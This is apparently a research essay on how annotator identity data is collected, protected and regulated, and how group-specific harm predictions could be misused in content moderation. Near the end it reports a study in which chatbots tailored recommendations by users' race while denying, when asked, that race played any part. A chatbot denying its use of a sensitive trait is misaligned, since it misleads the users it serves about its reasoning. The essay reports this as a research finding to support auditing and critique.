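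How a rule is presented to annotators can change their judgments. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* describes an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. They were less willing to say that the outfit broke the code than that it had the features. Annotators who tick boxes such as "mentions a religion" and "uses an insult" may therefore flag posts that they would have allowed if they had known the consequence.

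The most serious drawback is that somebody has to decide which belief the rule will express. If a platform's lawyers write it without consulting Muslims, a coded insult may be left off the list, and well-trained annotators will mark it as acceptable every time. High agreement could even hide the problem, since no annotator would dissent.

Descriptive labels can help find such gaps. The platform could ask a sample of Muslim users which comments they find harmful and why, then compare their answers with the decisions made under the rule. If many of them object to a phrase that the rule allows, the platform has a reason to reconsider the rule, and their explanations may show what to add. The platform must still know which people in the sample are Muslim, but it does not need a model that predicts what Muslims think of every new comment.

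## What may annotators be asked about their identity, and on what terms?

Asking annotators whether they are Muslim can put those who answer honestly at risk. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig and colleagues point out that where a group faces serious persecution, its members may not be safe if they identify themselves and label texts. Even in safer countries, an employer or relative who saw the answers could hold them against the annotator.

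### What researchers collect

Kumar and colleagues surveyed the annotators of their toxicity data about their race, gender, LGBT status, education and politics, how important religion is to them, and whether they are parents. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) notes that researchers increasingly publish datasets with detailed information about annotators. For one of these datasets, people who read descriptions of events also reported their personality and their emotional state at the time.

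Some researchers work out people's traits without asking them. The same paper mentions a study of social norms that extracted demographics automatically from its data. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) uses annotators' remarks about themselves, on subjects from gender identity to cooking. Someone who makes such a remark in conversation may not expect a model to learn from it.

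*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) relies on annotators' past behaviour instead of demographic data because of concerns about using demographics to predict human behaviour. But behaviour can also reveal identity. Jernigan and Mistree (2009), whom the paper cites, found that a man's Facebook friendships could indicate whether he was gay.

### Answers that do not fit the menu

A questionnaire can give annotators some control over how they appear in the data. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which introduced the POPQUORN dataset, let them decline identity questions or describe themselves in their own words.

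"Prefer not to say" answers are awkward for a harm model that predicts by group, because it needs enough people in each category. In the sample of 5,002 annotators that Orlikowski and colleagues took from Kumar and colleagues' data, this answer was surprisingly most common for education (647 people), followed by age (568), gender (412) and sexual orientation (346).

Not all of these people refused to answer. The dataset records traits separately for each rating, and some annotators gave conflicting answers over the months of data collection. Orlikowski and colleagues kept each person's most frequent answer and used "Prefer not to say" when no single answer was most frequent. This handles typing errors sensibly, but a person who came out as non-binary halfway through could be recorded under their old gender.

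Fleisig and colleagues warn that questionnaires with broad categories may erase the experiences of smaller groups within each category, as a single "Muslim" box does for Shia Muslims. More specific boxes would help, but fewer people would tick each one, so those people would be easier to identify.

### Agreeing to label is not agreeing to represent

Suppose a woman takes a job rating 20 comments for research on toxic language and ticks "Muslim" on the form. A developer then trains a model to predict how she would rate comments she has never seen. A platform averages the predictions for her and twelve other Muslims and reports the result as the Muslim view.

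The annotator agreed to give 20 opinions. Nobody asked her whether a program could produce more opinions on her behalf, or whether her answers could be used as evidence of what other Muslims think. She might have refused, for example because she finds a comment insulting but opposes deleting it, or because she thinks nobody should report a single Muslim view.

Consent procedures in other language research can leave a lot unsaid. For *ezCoref* (2022), a project about which words in a text refer to the same thing, the researchers told annotators about the study's purpose, risks, task and pay, and promised to keep their personal information confidential. The paper says they will also release the annotators' demographics in anonymised form. They can keep both commitments only if nobody can work out whose data it is.

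*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of AI research tools, recruited people through the freelancing site Upwork. The offer described the task and the data involved, and anyone who accepted it also implicitly accepted an attached agreement, which the organisation uses for all its annotation projects on Upwork. This may have been adequate for a study that does not release protected demographic information, but accepting a general agreement is poor evidence that somebody consented to represent their religion.

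### What a consent form should disclose

Before joining the data for a group-conditioned harm model, an annotator would need to know:

- that a model will predict her judgments, and that its users may present them as her group's
- who may use the model, and whether they may use it to punish people
- who will see her individual answers, and whether anyone will publish them
- how somebody might identify her from those answers
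- how she can withdraw, and what withdrawing cannot undo.

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig and colleagues recommend telling annotators what their labels are for, including any punitive use. They cite a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, in which more than two-thirds thought knowing the purpose would help them. Knowing the purpose may also change how annotators label, since people judge more leniently when they think they are enforcing a rule. This is a reason to give every annotator the same explanation rather than to withhold it.

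It is harder to decide what to publish. The same paper warns that richer data reduces privacy, but also recommends releasing individual labels where possible because merging them loses information. Once people have downloaded a public file, its owner cannot recall it. It is safer to share individual answers only with researchers who apply and accept conditions on their use.

Nobody can list every later use in advance, and many projects with different aims have already used Kumar and colleagues' data. A consent form could therefore list the original study, other academic research, commercial models and public release as separate choices. Someone who agreed only to the first two would still contribute to research without having their data used in a product.

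### Removing a person from a trained model

An annotator's labels are easy to withdraw before a model is trained on them. After training, how easy this is depends on the model. In the one that Orlikowski and colleagues built, each annotator has an output layer of 1,538 adjustable numbers, which a developer can delete. But the annotator's labels also helped to adjust the shared encoder, which has about 125 million numbers, and nobody can identify which of those came from her.

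The surest remedy is to train the model again without her labels. That is realistic for this model, because one round of training and testing took about three and a half hours on a single graphics card. Retraining a large commercial model every time somebody withdraws would cost far more. Retraining also doesn't remove her labels from copies of the data or models that other people have already made.

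When a group is small, withdrawing can expose an annotator's ratings. Suppose a platform reports that 12 of 23 non-binary annotators found a comment harmful. One person withdraws, and the figure becomes 11 of 22. Anyone who knows who left can work out that this person rated the comment harmful. To prevent this, the platform could update its figures only after several people have joined or left.

### Pay, dependence and the burden on small groups

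Annotators who rely on the income may not feel free to refuse an identity question, especially if they suspect the employer will replace them next time. An option to decline protects them only if declining has no effect on their pay or future work. Extra pay for members of a rare group is also a problem, because it rewards anyone who claims to belong.

Hourly pay also covers only the time spent labelling. *ezCoref* paid annotators at least $13.50 an hour. At that rate, the woman in the example would earn $2.25 for ten minutes of rating comments, while a model based on her answers could keep producing judgments in her place for years. A developer could pay her a separate fee for that use, which would also make it clear that she is agreeing to it as well as to the labelling.

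If every group has to supply the same number of ratings, each member of a smaller group has to do more. Each pool of annotators in Goyal and colleagues' study gave 127,500 ratings. Spread over the 2,450 women in the sample of 5,002, that would be 52 ratings each. Spread over its 23 non-binary annotators, it would be about 5,500 each, or 46 hours of work at 30 seconds per comment. Many of those comments might be insults aimed at non-binary people.

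*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* warns that this can be an undue burden, especially when the group gets no better service in return. It suggests methods that learn from fewer labels. A project could also ask small groups only about comments that concern them.

### Finding one person among 5,002

Removing names does not make a dataset anonymous. Orlikowski and colleagues' sample includes 23 non-binary people. Leaving aside "Other" and "Prefer not to say", the paper's appendix lists six age bands and eight levels of education. That gives 48 possible combinations for 23 people, so age and education together could single some of them out.

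The 23 non-binary annotators can form at most 11 groups of two or more, so **at least 37 of the 48 cells must hold one non-binary person or none**. The paper gives only the totals for each trait, so the exact arrangement is unknown. If non-binary annotators had the same mix of ages and education as everyone else, and age and education were unrelated, we would expect about 35 empty cells, eight with one person and five with several. Non-binary annotators may be younger than average, which would put more of them in the same cells.

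Being the only annotator in a demographic cell is dangerous when somebody knows that you took part. Suppose Sam, a 58-year-old non-binary person with a doctorate, mentions taking part in the study on a forum for crowd workers. If only one row in the data fits that description, a forum reader with access to the data can find Sam's sexual orientation and about 20 of Sam's ratings. A reader who didn't know that Sam took part couldn't be sure the row was Sam's, because other people in the United States fit the same description.

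Only one annotator in the sample has their gender listed as "Other", so gender alone singles that person out, without being combined with other traits. The appendix reports the models' accuracy for each gender category, so the figure for "Other" is based on one person. That figure reveals little by itself, but a table of average ratings in the same format would have published that person's average.

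Leaving out ID numbers is not enough either. The data that Fleisig and colleagues used had none, but so few annotators had the same combination of survey and demographic answers that the researchers could use these combinations as substitute IDs.

Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that models of many annotators may carry less privacy risk if developers effectively combine the individual predictions. But a doubled sample would include only about 46 non-binary people, still fewer than the number of cells.

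Gordon and colleagues discuss the same danger in *Jury Learning*, whose juries depend on private traits such as sexual orientation. They warn that an attacker could recover data from the system or link its records to another source, such as a second survey where an annotator might give the same answers along with her name. They want future projects to tell annotators that others may be able to recover their traits. They leave open how to balance annotators' privacy against the benefits of using their demographics.

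### Why privacy protection costs small groups most

In 2002, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney proposed a standard called k-anonymity. It requires every combination of identifying traits that appears in a dataset to belong to at least *k* people. With *k* = 5, no reader could narrow Sam down to fewer than five rows.

The 23 non-binary annotators could fill at most four cells of five people each. To meet the standard, a researcher would have to merge most age bands and education levels for them, or delete some people's records. The 2,450 women average 51 per cell, so the researcher could keep the details of most of them, although a few cells, such as women over 65 who did not finish high school, would also be too small. The dataset could then show how age affects women's judgments, but not how it affects those of non-binary people.

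K-anonymity can also fail completely. If all five people in Sam's cell are bisexual, a reader learns Sam's sexual orientation without knowing which row is Sam's.

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, protects people by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the procedure that produces the published result. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

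Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε limits how much one person can affect the result. With ε = 1, changing one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

To publish how many members of a group found a comment harmful, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε people. That is 1.4 people when ε = 1, however large the group is. Publishing 20 such counts about the same people reveals more, so the simplest way to keep the same overall guarantee is to use ε = 0.05 for each. The noise then grows to 28 people per count. As a percentage of each group, the standard deviation is:

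| Group | Size | One count | Each of 20 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,450 | 0.06 points | 1.2 points |
| Non-binary people | 23 | 6.1 points | 123 points |

The figures for women remain useful, while the 20 figures for non-binary people are worthless. More efficient methods would add less noise, but the same amount of noise would still distort the percentage for non-binary people about 107 times as much as the percentage for women.

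Differential privacy can also protect a model during training, by limiting how much each example can change the model and adding noise to the changes. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that this reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups. A developer who uses it to protect non-binary annotators may therefore get a model that predicts their judgments less accurately. Gordon and colleagues recommend exploring differential privacy but did not test it.

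### Survey answers that give away race and gender

A developer might try to avoid the problem by asking about habits and opinions instead of identity. Jaggi and colleagues, who used survey answers to help predict toxicity ratings, also tested how much those answers reveal about identity. The survey, again from Kumar and colleagues' data, asked about things like social media use and whether toxic comments are a problem. The researchers compared a model's guesses with a baseline that they describe as always choosing the most common answer:

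| Trait | Guess from survey answers | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 47% | 9% |
| Gender | 63% | 52% |
| Education | 57% | 52% |
| Political stance | 48% | 40% |
| Importance of religion | 37% | 31% |
| LGBT status | 38% | 81% |

Jaggi and colleagues conclude that answers to seemingly innocuous questions can predict demographics, especially race and gender, substantially better than chance. With the survey answers, about 11 more out of every 100 guesses about gender were correct.

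The race result is less clear. A baseline of 9% would mean that no race made up more than 9% of the test cases, but 74% of the annotators in the dataset were White. If the test cases resembled the dataset, always guessing "White" would have easily beaten the model. The survey may well reveal something about race, but it is unclear from these figures how much.

On LGBT status, the model did much worse than the baseline. LGBT annotators may still be at risk, because somebody who wants to expose them does not need to be right about everyone. Suppose 19% of annotators are LGBT, and somebody can use the survey to find a subgroup in which 40% are. Guessing that a member of that subgroup is LGBT would usually be wrong, but members would be about twice as likely to be LGBT as the average annotator, and people might treat them accordingly.

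Fleisig and colleagues see a benefit in questions that only partly reveal demographics. A question about social media use, for example, gives some information about age without establishing it for certain, so a project can choose how much to learn. They also found that race and the answers to two questions about online life predicted ratings about as well as full demographics, so a project can ask for less. Jaggi and colleagues instead want researchers to look for questions that help predict ratings without revealing demographics. Such questions may be hard to find when a group's members rate comments differently because of the group's experiences.

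### What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations established in the EU even when the annotators live elsewhere. Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data. These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include age, gender or education.

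The prohibition has exceptions, and two are especially relevant to annotation:

- **Explicit consent**, under Article 9(2)(a), must be for one or more specified purposes. An annotator who ticks "Muslim" has answered a question, but she has not expressly agreed to a use of the answer. Under Article 7, she can withdraw her consent at any time, as easily as she gave it, although this does not make earlier processing unlawful.
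- **Scientific research and statistics**, under Article 9(2)(j), can proceed without consent if EU or national law provides for it, the processing is necessary and proportionate, and there are suitable safeguards. The details therefore vary between countries. Article 17 also lets researchers keep data if erasing it would seriously impair the research.

A university that compares how religious groups label texts might qualify for the research exception, but a platform that sells the finished model would have trouble arguing that the sale is research.

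The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but replacing names with codes does not make data anonymous if somebody could reasonably link the answers back to a person. Sam's row might therefore still be personal data.

The law also protects some information that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. In case C-184/20, the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials to declare their private interests for publication online. The declarations could include a partner's name, from which readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. In August 2022 the court ruled that publishing such information counts as processing special-category data. In its 2024 ruling in case C-21/23, it treated customers' orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the medicines might be for someone else.

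A project that deletes the column for religion or sexual orientation may therefore still fall under Article 9's stricter rules if someone can deduce those traits from the remaining answers. Neither case establishes how accurate a statistical guess from survey answers must be for those rules to apply.

The EU's 2024 AI Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special-category (sensitive) data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 4a, which extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to its explanatory text, they may use such data only exceptionally and where strictly necessary, with the same safeguards. The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for the permission to remain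 strictly limited in this way, according to the National Law Review.

The safeguards in the 2024 Act require a provider to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must also restrict access to the sensitive data, must not pass it to other parties, and must delete it after correcting the bias. Anyone who relies on this permission therefore cannot publish a dataset that includes annotators' religions.

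The permission fits an audit of whether a filter works equally well for Muslims and non-Muslims. It fits a group-conditioned harm model less well, because predicting what Muslims think of each new comment is part of the product's normal operation, not a check for bias. A developer could argue that the predictions correct a bias in majority voting, but would still have to show that nothing less intrusive would work.

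Academic researchers may not be able to use the permission. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes from the Act AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also leaves the GDPR in force, so such projects would still need consent or another exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

### Can individuals consent on behalf of a group?

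Suppose 200 Muslim annotators give explicit, informed consent, and nobody can identify them. A platform uses their ratings to decide what Muslims find harmful. If the model is wrong, the consequences fall on millions of Muslims whom nobody asked. The annotators' consent doesn't cover those consequences, because they can accept risks only for themselves.

From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who understood that it was for diabetes research. Researchers later used the samples in genetic studies of schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and some of their findings conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples. Better consent forms would have helped the donors, but the later studies were also about Havasupai people who had never given blood.

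Indigenous data sovereignty addresses this by giving Indigenous peoples a right to govern data about them. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* mentions it as a community-led way to preserve ownership of data. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, require collective benefit, authority to control the data, responsibility and ethics. In practice, a tribal government might review a project before it starts, restrict later uses of the data and see the results before publication. Individuals could still refuse to take part in a project the tribe had approved.

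This arrangement is hard to copy for Muslims, women or gay people, who have no government that could decide for them. A developer who asks an advocacy organisation for permission is still choosing who speaks for the group. A veto could also block useful research, for instance if a religious body refused to let anyone ask its gay members about abuse.

Other groups can have some collective control without a veto. A project could randomly select members of the group for a paid panel, let them reject particular uses of the data, and publish their reasons, including those of dissenters. It could also license the data on terms that forbid the uses the panel rejected. A panel of Muslims would not speak for all Muslims, but it could object to a harm that no individual consent form covers.

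### When nobody asks about identity

A model can be less accurate for some groups of annotators, and researchers can't show this without identity data. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus and colleagues, 2021), which Jaggi and colleagues cite, describes how privacy laws and organisational constraints make demographic data difficult to collect. Its title is also the usual argument for collecting the data. Gordon and colleagues could find that a standard model made larger errors for Black annotators only because the dataset recorded race.

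Some tests need no information about annotators. For example, a developer can check whether a model scores comments about two groups differently by replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in the same comment. This doesn't show whether the model's scores match what Muslims consider harmful.

Measuring that requires knowing some people's identities, but it may not require many people or keeping their data for long. Suppose a filter contradicts 20% of non-Muslims' judgments and 30% of Muslims'. A study with about 290 people from each group, each judging one comment, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An independent auditor could collect the answers, report only the error rates and then delete the data linking people to their religion.

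The argument from measurement therefore supports a limited audit much better than it supports a permanent database of annotators' identities. Training a group-conditioned harm model on annotators' labels requires more annotators, more ratings from each and usually longer data storage than an audit does, so developers have to justify the extra data collection separately.

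## How could group-specific harm predictions be misused in content moderation?

To moderate posts using harm scores, a platform needs a decision rule that sets whose scores count, how to combine them and how high the result must be before the platform acts. Suppose a model gives a post a predicted harm of 0.62 for the group the post is about, which makes up 20% of users, and 0.38 for everyone else. The platform removes posts that score above 0.5.

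| Decision rule | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target group decides | 0.62 | Removed |
| Average over all users (0.2 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.38) | 0.428 | Stays |
| Average of the two groups, counted equally | 0.50 | Stays, but would go under "0.5 or above" |
| Remove if either group is above 0.5 | 0.62 | Removed |
| Remove only if both groups are above 0.5 | 0.38 | Stays |

The predictions are the same in every row, so their accuracy is no basis for choosing between the rules, as in the earlier example with ten annotators. Whoever writes the rule therefore has a lot of power over borderline posts.

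### Facebook's new rule for hate speech

In 2020, Facebook changed how its automated systems handled hate speech against different groups, according to internal documents described in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020). The systems had previously treated "White people are stupid" the same as an antisemitic slur. Engineers then scored types of attack by severity and stopped the automatic deletion of contemptuous comments about White people, men and Americans. Such comments still counted as hate speech, and users could still report them. The change reduced deletions by roughly 10,000 a day.

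The new rule gave weight to the group a comment attacked. It did not predict what each group thinks, so it was not a group-conditioned harm model, but the research behind it began with people's judgments. In 2019, more than 10,000 users rated 75 examples of hate speech, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the Press Herald. Almost all of the ten examples they rated worst were attacks on minorities.

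Facebook's researchers proposed automatic removal only for attacks on Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race, plus direct threats against anyone. Executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020. They objected that it protected too few groups, since the software would have stopped automatically deleting attacks on women or Mexicans. A document prepared for one executive also warned that "conservative partners" might resist.

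The old rule was neutral as written but affected groups unequally. According to an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90% of hate speech takedowns concerned contempt for White people and men, although the period this figure covers is unclear. Black users also had posts about racism deleted. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page, told Dwoskin and colleagues that she had learned to write "wipipo" instead of "white" to avoid deletion.

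Written rules for human moderators can have odd effects too. Huddleston (2017) described a ProPublica report that Facebook's guidelines protected white men but not Black children. The guidelines covered only groups defined entirely by protected traits, such as race and sex, so they excluded Black children because age was not a protected trait.

### When software misreads a community's own language

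Some of the best-documented moderation errors come from ignoring who is speaking. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a model on a widely used set of tweets. It flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, 95%.

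The model's overall accuracy hid its overuse of the "offensive" label on African American English tweets, because accuracy was higher for those tweets (94.3%) than for White-aligned English tweets (87.5%). Annotators had labeled most of the African American English tweets in that dataset offensive, so a model that overused the label would still usually agree with the annotators.

Words that a community has reclaimed cause similar errors. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes earlier work in which models treated harmless uses of "gay" as toxic because the word appeared as an insult in so many training examples. People at Facebook told the Washington Post that the company exempted many slurs from automatic deletion because its software could not recognise friendly uses within a community. This leaves hostile uses online until someone reports them.

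Human review does not always solve this. Meta removed an Instagram post that listed Arabic insults for effeminate men in order to reclaim them, although its policy already allowed this use. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in 2022.

Sap and colleagues also tested a remedy by asking workers to judge 1,351 tweets and telling some workers each tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. Without that information, workers said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% for workers who knew the dialect and 30.1% for those prompted to think about race. Some of these changes may not have been corrections, because three-quarters of the workers were White and some may have been trying not to seem prejudiced.

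This remedy relies on a guess about the author's identity, so a platform may allow the same phrase from one person but not from another. Using identity this way makes several kinds of misuse possible, although a platform that ignores identity will misread some communities.

### Choosing groups to get a wanted verdict

A platform owner who wants a post gone can look for a group whose predicted judgment would justify removing it, then declare that group relevant. Inaccurate predictions make this easy. If 45% of each of ten groups would call a post harmful, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the chance that at least one estimate is above 50% is more than 97%, even though no group has a majority that would call the post harmful.

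In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested how assigned political roles affect language models' judgments of harm. They had models answer a political questionnaire in the roles of 200,000 invented people, then classify harmful content in the most politically extreme of those roles. The role had little effect on overall accuracy, but models in roles with different politics differed in how readily they called content harmful. On a test about political targets, models tended to defend their assigned side and play down harm involving the other side.

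Equal accuracy is compatible with very different moderation. Take 1,000 posts, half of them harmful:

| | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Total flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role A | 450 | 100 | 550 | 85% |
| Role B | 400 | 50 | 450 | 85% |

An owner who wants stricter moderation could choose role A and truthfully say that it is as accurate as role B. That choice would hurt people whose harmless posts are removed, while role B would leave more abuse for its targets to read.

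Civelli and colleagues show that such a choice would work, but they don't show that a platform has made it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their jury system to exclude a relevant group on purpose. To explain decisions, they search for the smallest change in jury seats that reverses a verdict, but an owner could also use this search to find the least noticeable way to get a different verdict.

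Seeking out a particular group's opinion can be legitimate. Facebook's researchers sought out White conservatives because they expected the company's leaders to object on conservatives' behalf. The researchers risked finding evidence against their own proposal, since these participants could have disagreed with other users about the worst posts, though they largely agreed. An owner who keeps trying groups until one agrees avoids that risk by disregarding the groups that disagree.

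### Blaming a simulated community

Gordon and colleagues also warn of "abdication of responsibility", in which a platform uses a simulated jury to avoid taking a position on a difficult issue and then blames the jury for the result. This is possible because their system leaves open who controls the jury, which comments go to it, and how much its verdict counts relative to other software or a moderator's opinion. They conclude that the organisation using the system remains responsible for the decisions.

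Compare two messages to someone whose post has disappeared:

- "Muslim members of our community found your post harmful."
- "We removed your post because we remove anything that our software estimates more than half of Muslim readers would call harmful."

The first message is false if no Muslim user saw the post. It protects the platform from criticism and encourages the author to resent Muslims, who had no part in the decision. The second identifies the platform as the decision-maker and gives the author a rule to dispute.

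A simulated community can also produce verdicts that no real annotator gave. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models with human annotators on four moderation datasets. They call a model's label a "ghost prediction" when none of the people who labelled that text chose it. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were more confident in their ghost predictions than the two smaller ones. A platform that sends moderators only the cases where its model is uncertain could therefore miss some posts that the model labels differently from every human annotator.

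Lai and colleagues also examined whose judgments the models resembled. They calculated how surprising each annotator's labels were given the model's predictions, and summarised each annotator's scores in three numbers. They summarised the model's ghost predictions in the same way, then found the quarter of annotators whose numbers were most similar to the model's. If identity made no difference, about 25% of any group should be in that quarter.

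Only one dataset's annotators were balanced enough for this comparison. When the models' profiles came from the other three datasets, the quarter contained 21% to 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 28% to 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. These figures barely changed from model to model. Lai and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining texts underrepresent sub-Saharan African views of what is offensive, but did not test this.

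The evidence for a difference is weak. About 36 of the 169 men in the sub-Saharan group were in the closest quarter, compared with the 42 expected by chance. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about 15% of the time for one group, and the study compared ten. When the models' profiles came from the same dataset as the annotators, the men's share varied from 13% to 27%, depending on the model. The stable results could partly come from reducing every profile to three numbers. Tests against randomised scores indicated that the similarities as a whole were not due to chance, but this does not establish the ranking of particular groups.

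Platforms have already avoided scrutiny without simulated juries. Laura Murphy, who led an independent civil rights audit of Facebook, said the company had told her it did not record which groups hate speech attacked. Facebook's researchers had found in 2019 that 55% of the content users reported as most harmful attacked four minorities. Facebook said it had approached the audit with openness. A company in this position could also cite a harm model to deflect scrutiny, but this is a foreseeable risk rather than an established practice.

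### Applying different rules by inferred identity

A platform could guess that a user is Muslim and hide whatever it predicts Muslims dislike. It could also guess authors' race and hold some groups to a stricter standard than others. The platform might get fewer complaints, but this would harm users who want to see the hidden posts, authors held to the stricter standard, and everyone the software puts in the wrong group.

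When a group is small, software often labels people as members who are not. Suppose 5% of users are Muslim, and the software correctly classifies 90% of both Muslims and non-Muslims. Of every 1,000 users, it labels 45 Muslims and 95 non-Muslims as Muslim, so about two-thirds of the people who get the "Muslim" filter are not Muslim.

Chatbots already change their answers based on the user's race without disclosing it. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven chatbots about 120,000 artificial requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations. Some requests stated the user's race, some only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an organisation that mostly serves Black people, and others gave no clue. The researchers used government data to measure how many people of the user's race lived in each recommended neighbourhood or attended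 each university.

They then asked the chatbots whether race had influenced the recommendations. When Gemini 1.5 Pro denied using a Black user's race, the neighbourhoods it recommended were still 17.8% Black on average, compared with 11.3% when users had revealed nothing. Every chatbot showed this kind of discrepancy for non-White users. When users only hinted at their race, the chatbots acknowledged its influence at most 7.7% of the time. Writing in African American English had a minimal effect on the recommendations by itself.

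Recommendations made without identity information did not suit everyone equally. White users got similar results whether or not they stated their race, but other users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that matched their group. Kantharuban and colleagues accept that some people want recommendations based on race, such as a Black student looking for a historically Black university. They object when the system infers a user's race and uses it without telling the user or letting them refuse.

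The study tested advice from chatbots that are now old, not moderation. But it shows why asking a moderation system whether it considered race is not enough. An auditor should submit the same post from accounts that differ only in clues about identity and compare the results, which would reveal different treatment even if the system's answer was no.

### Silencing critics in their own group's name

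A rule that lets the target group decide is meant to protect its members from outsiders, but it can also work against members. For example, a Muslim woman might accuse the leaders of her mosque of hiding abuse. If the model predicts, even correctly, that 62% of Muslims would call her post harmful, the platform deletes it under this rule. The deletion shields the leaders from criticism and prevents other members from judging the accusation for themselves. She is in the same position as Green's internal minorities, except that the platform enforces the larger group's view.

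A group's leaders could also influence whose views the platform treats as the group's. They might nominate the group's annotators or urge followers to report certain posts as offensive, which would make a campaign look like an opinion the group shares.

Governments that suppress minorities in a religion's name could use group-specific harm predictions to justify censorship. In December 2020, Pakistan's telecommunications regulator sent notices to Google and Wikipedia about what it called sacrilegious content. It objected to a version of the Quran that Ahmadis had uploaded and to articles that described their leader as a Muslim. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, but Pakistan's constitution classifies them as non-Muslims. The case shows a motive for this misuse, but not a government using group predictions. A regulator with such predictions could present its demand as a measurement of Muslims'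 feelings, and a platform might find it harder to refuse.

A written rule about what a post says would limit the danger of misuse. For example, a rule against attacking people for being Muslim would exclude most criticism of leaders and beliefs. Asking whether Muslims would find a post harmful covers a Muslim's criticism of an imam as well as insults to Muslims.

### Finding what hurts a group most

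A tool that identifies the comments most likely to distress a group can help moderators deal with them first. A harasser or propagandist could use the same information to do more damage, including to the annotators whose honest answers made the predictions possible.

Hostile campaigns already choose their audiences by identity. A US Senate committee concluded in 2019 that Russia's Internet Research Agency had targeted African Americans more than any other group in its online campaign around the 2016 election. That campaign is not evidence that anyone has used a harm model to choose what to say. People who want to insult a minority already know plenty of insults, and current models are poor at predicting how a group's reaction to a particular text will differ from its usual reaction. Harm models may therefore add little risk today, but the risk would grow as their predictions improved.

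Public access can increase this risk. Gordon and colleagues suggest that organisations using juries should give the public an interactive version, so that anyone can see how different juries would decide. This would help people catch an organisation that picks convenient groups, but unrestricted access would also help people who want to cause harm. A platform could instead publish its rule and error rates but let only approved auditors test new text.

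### What safeguards can prevent

Gordon and colleagues want platforms to publish the makeup of their juries and let people challenge it. They compare this to a *Batson* challenge, which lets a party in an American court object when the other side appears to have removed jurors for a forbidden reason such as race. The comparison is imperfect because *Batson* challenges enforce a ban on selecting jurors by race, while their system lets developers select jurors that way. People challenging a platform would instead have to argue that its choice of groups doesn't fit the purpose it announced.

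Each safeguard works better against some misuses than others. The ratings here are judgments based on how the safeguards work, not results from trials:

| Misuse | Publishing groups and rules | Right to challenge them | Human appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing convenient groups | Strong, if published before any verdict | Strong | Corrects individual posts |
| Blaming a simulated community | Strong | Some help | Some help, if a person gives reasons |
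| Different rules by inferred identity | Weak, unless users see what the platform inferred | Some help | None for readers who never see a hidden post |
| Silencing a group's critics | Weak, since the prediction may be accurate | Some help, if critics can use it | Strong, if the reviewer is independent |
| Finding what hurts a group | Can make it worse | None | None |

If an owner can change the groups after seeing the verdict, the published list will only justify a decision already made. A dated record of every change, with the verdicts before and after it, would show when this had happened.

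Platforms can also withdraw protections they offer voluntarily. According to the NZ Herald, Facebook decided in 2019 to rely more on AI and spend less on human moderation of hate speech, and made decisions harder to appeal. The company replied that it aimed to reduce how much hate speech people see.

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires some safeguards. Under Article 14, platforms must explain their moderation rules, including their use of algorithms and human review, and apply those rules with regard for fundamental rights. Article 17 entitles people to specific reasons when a platform removes or demotes their content for being illegal or against its rules. The explanation must cover the facts behind the decision and any use of automated tools.

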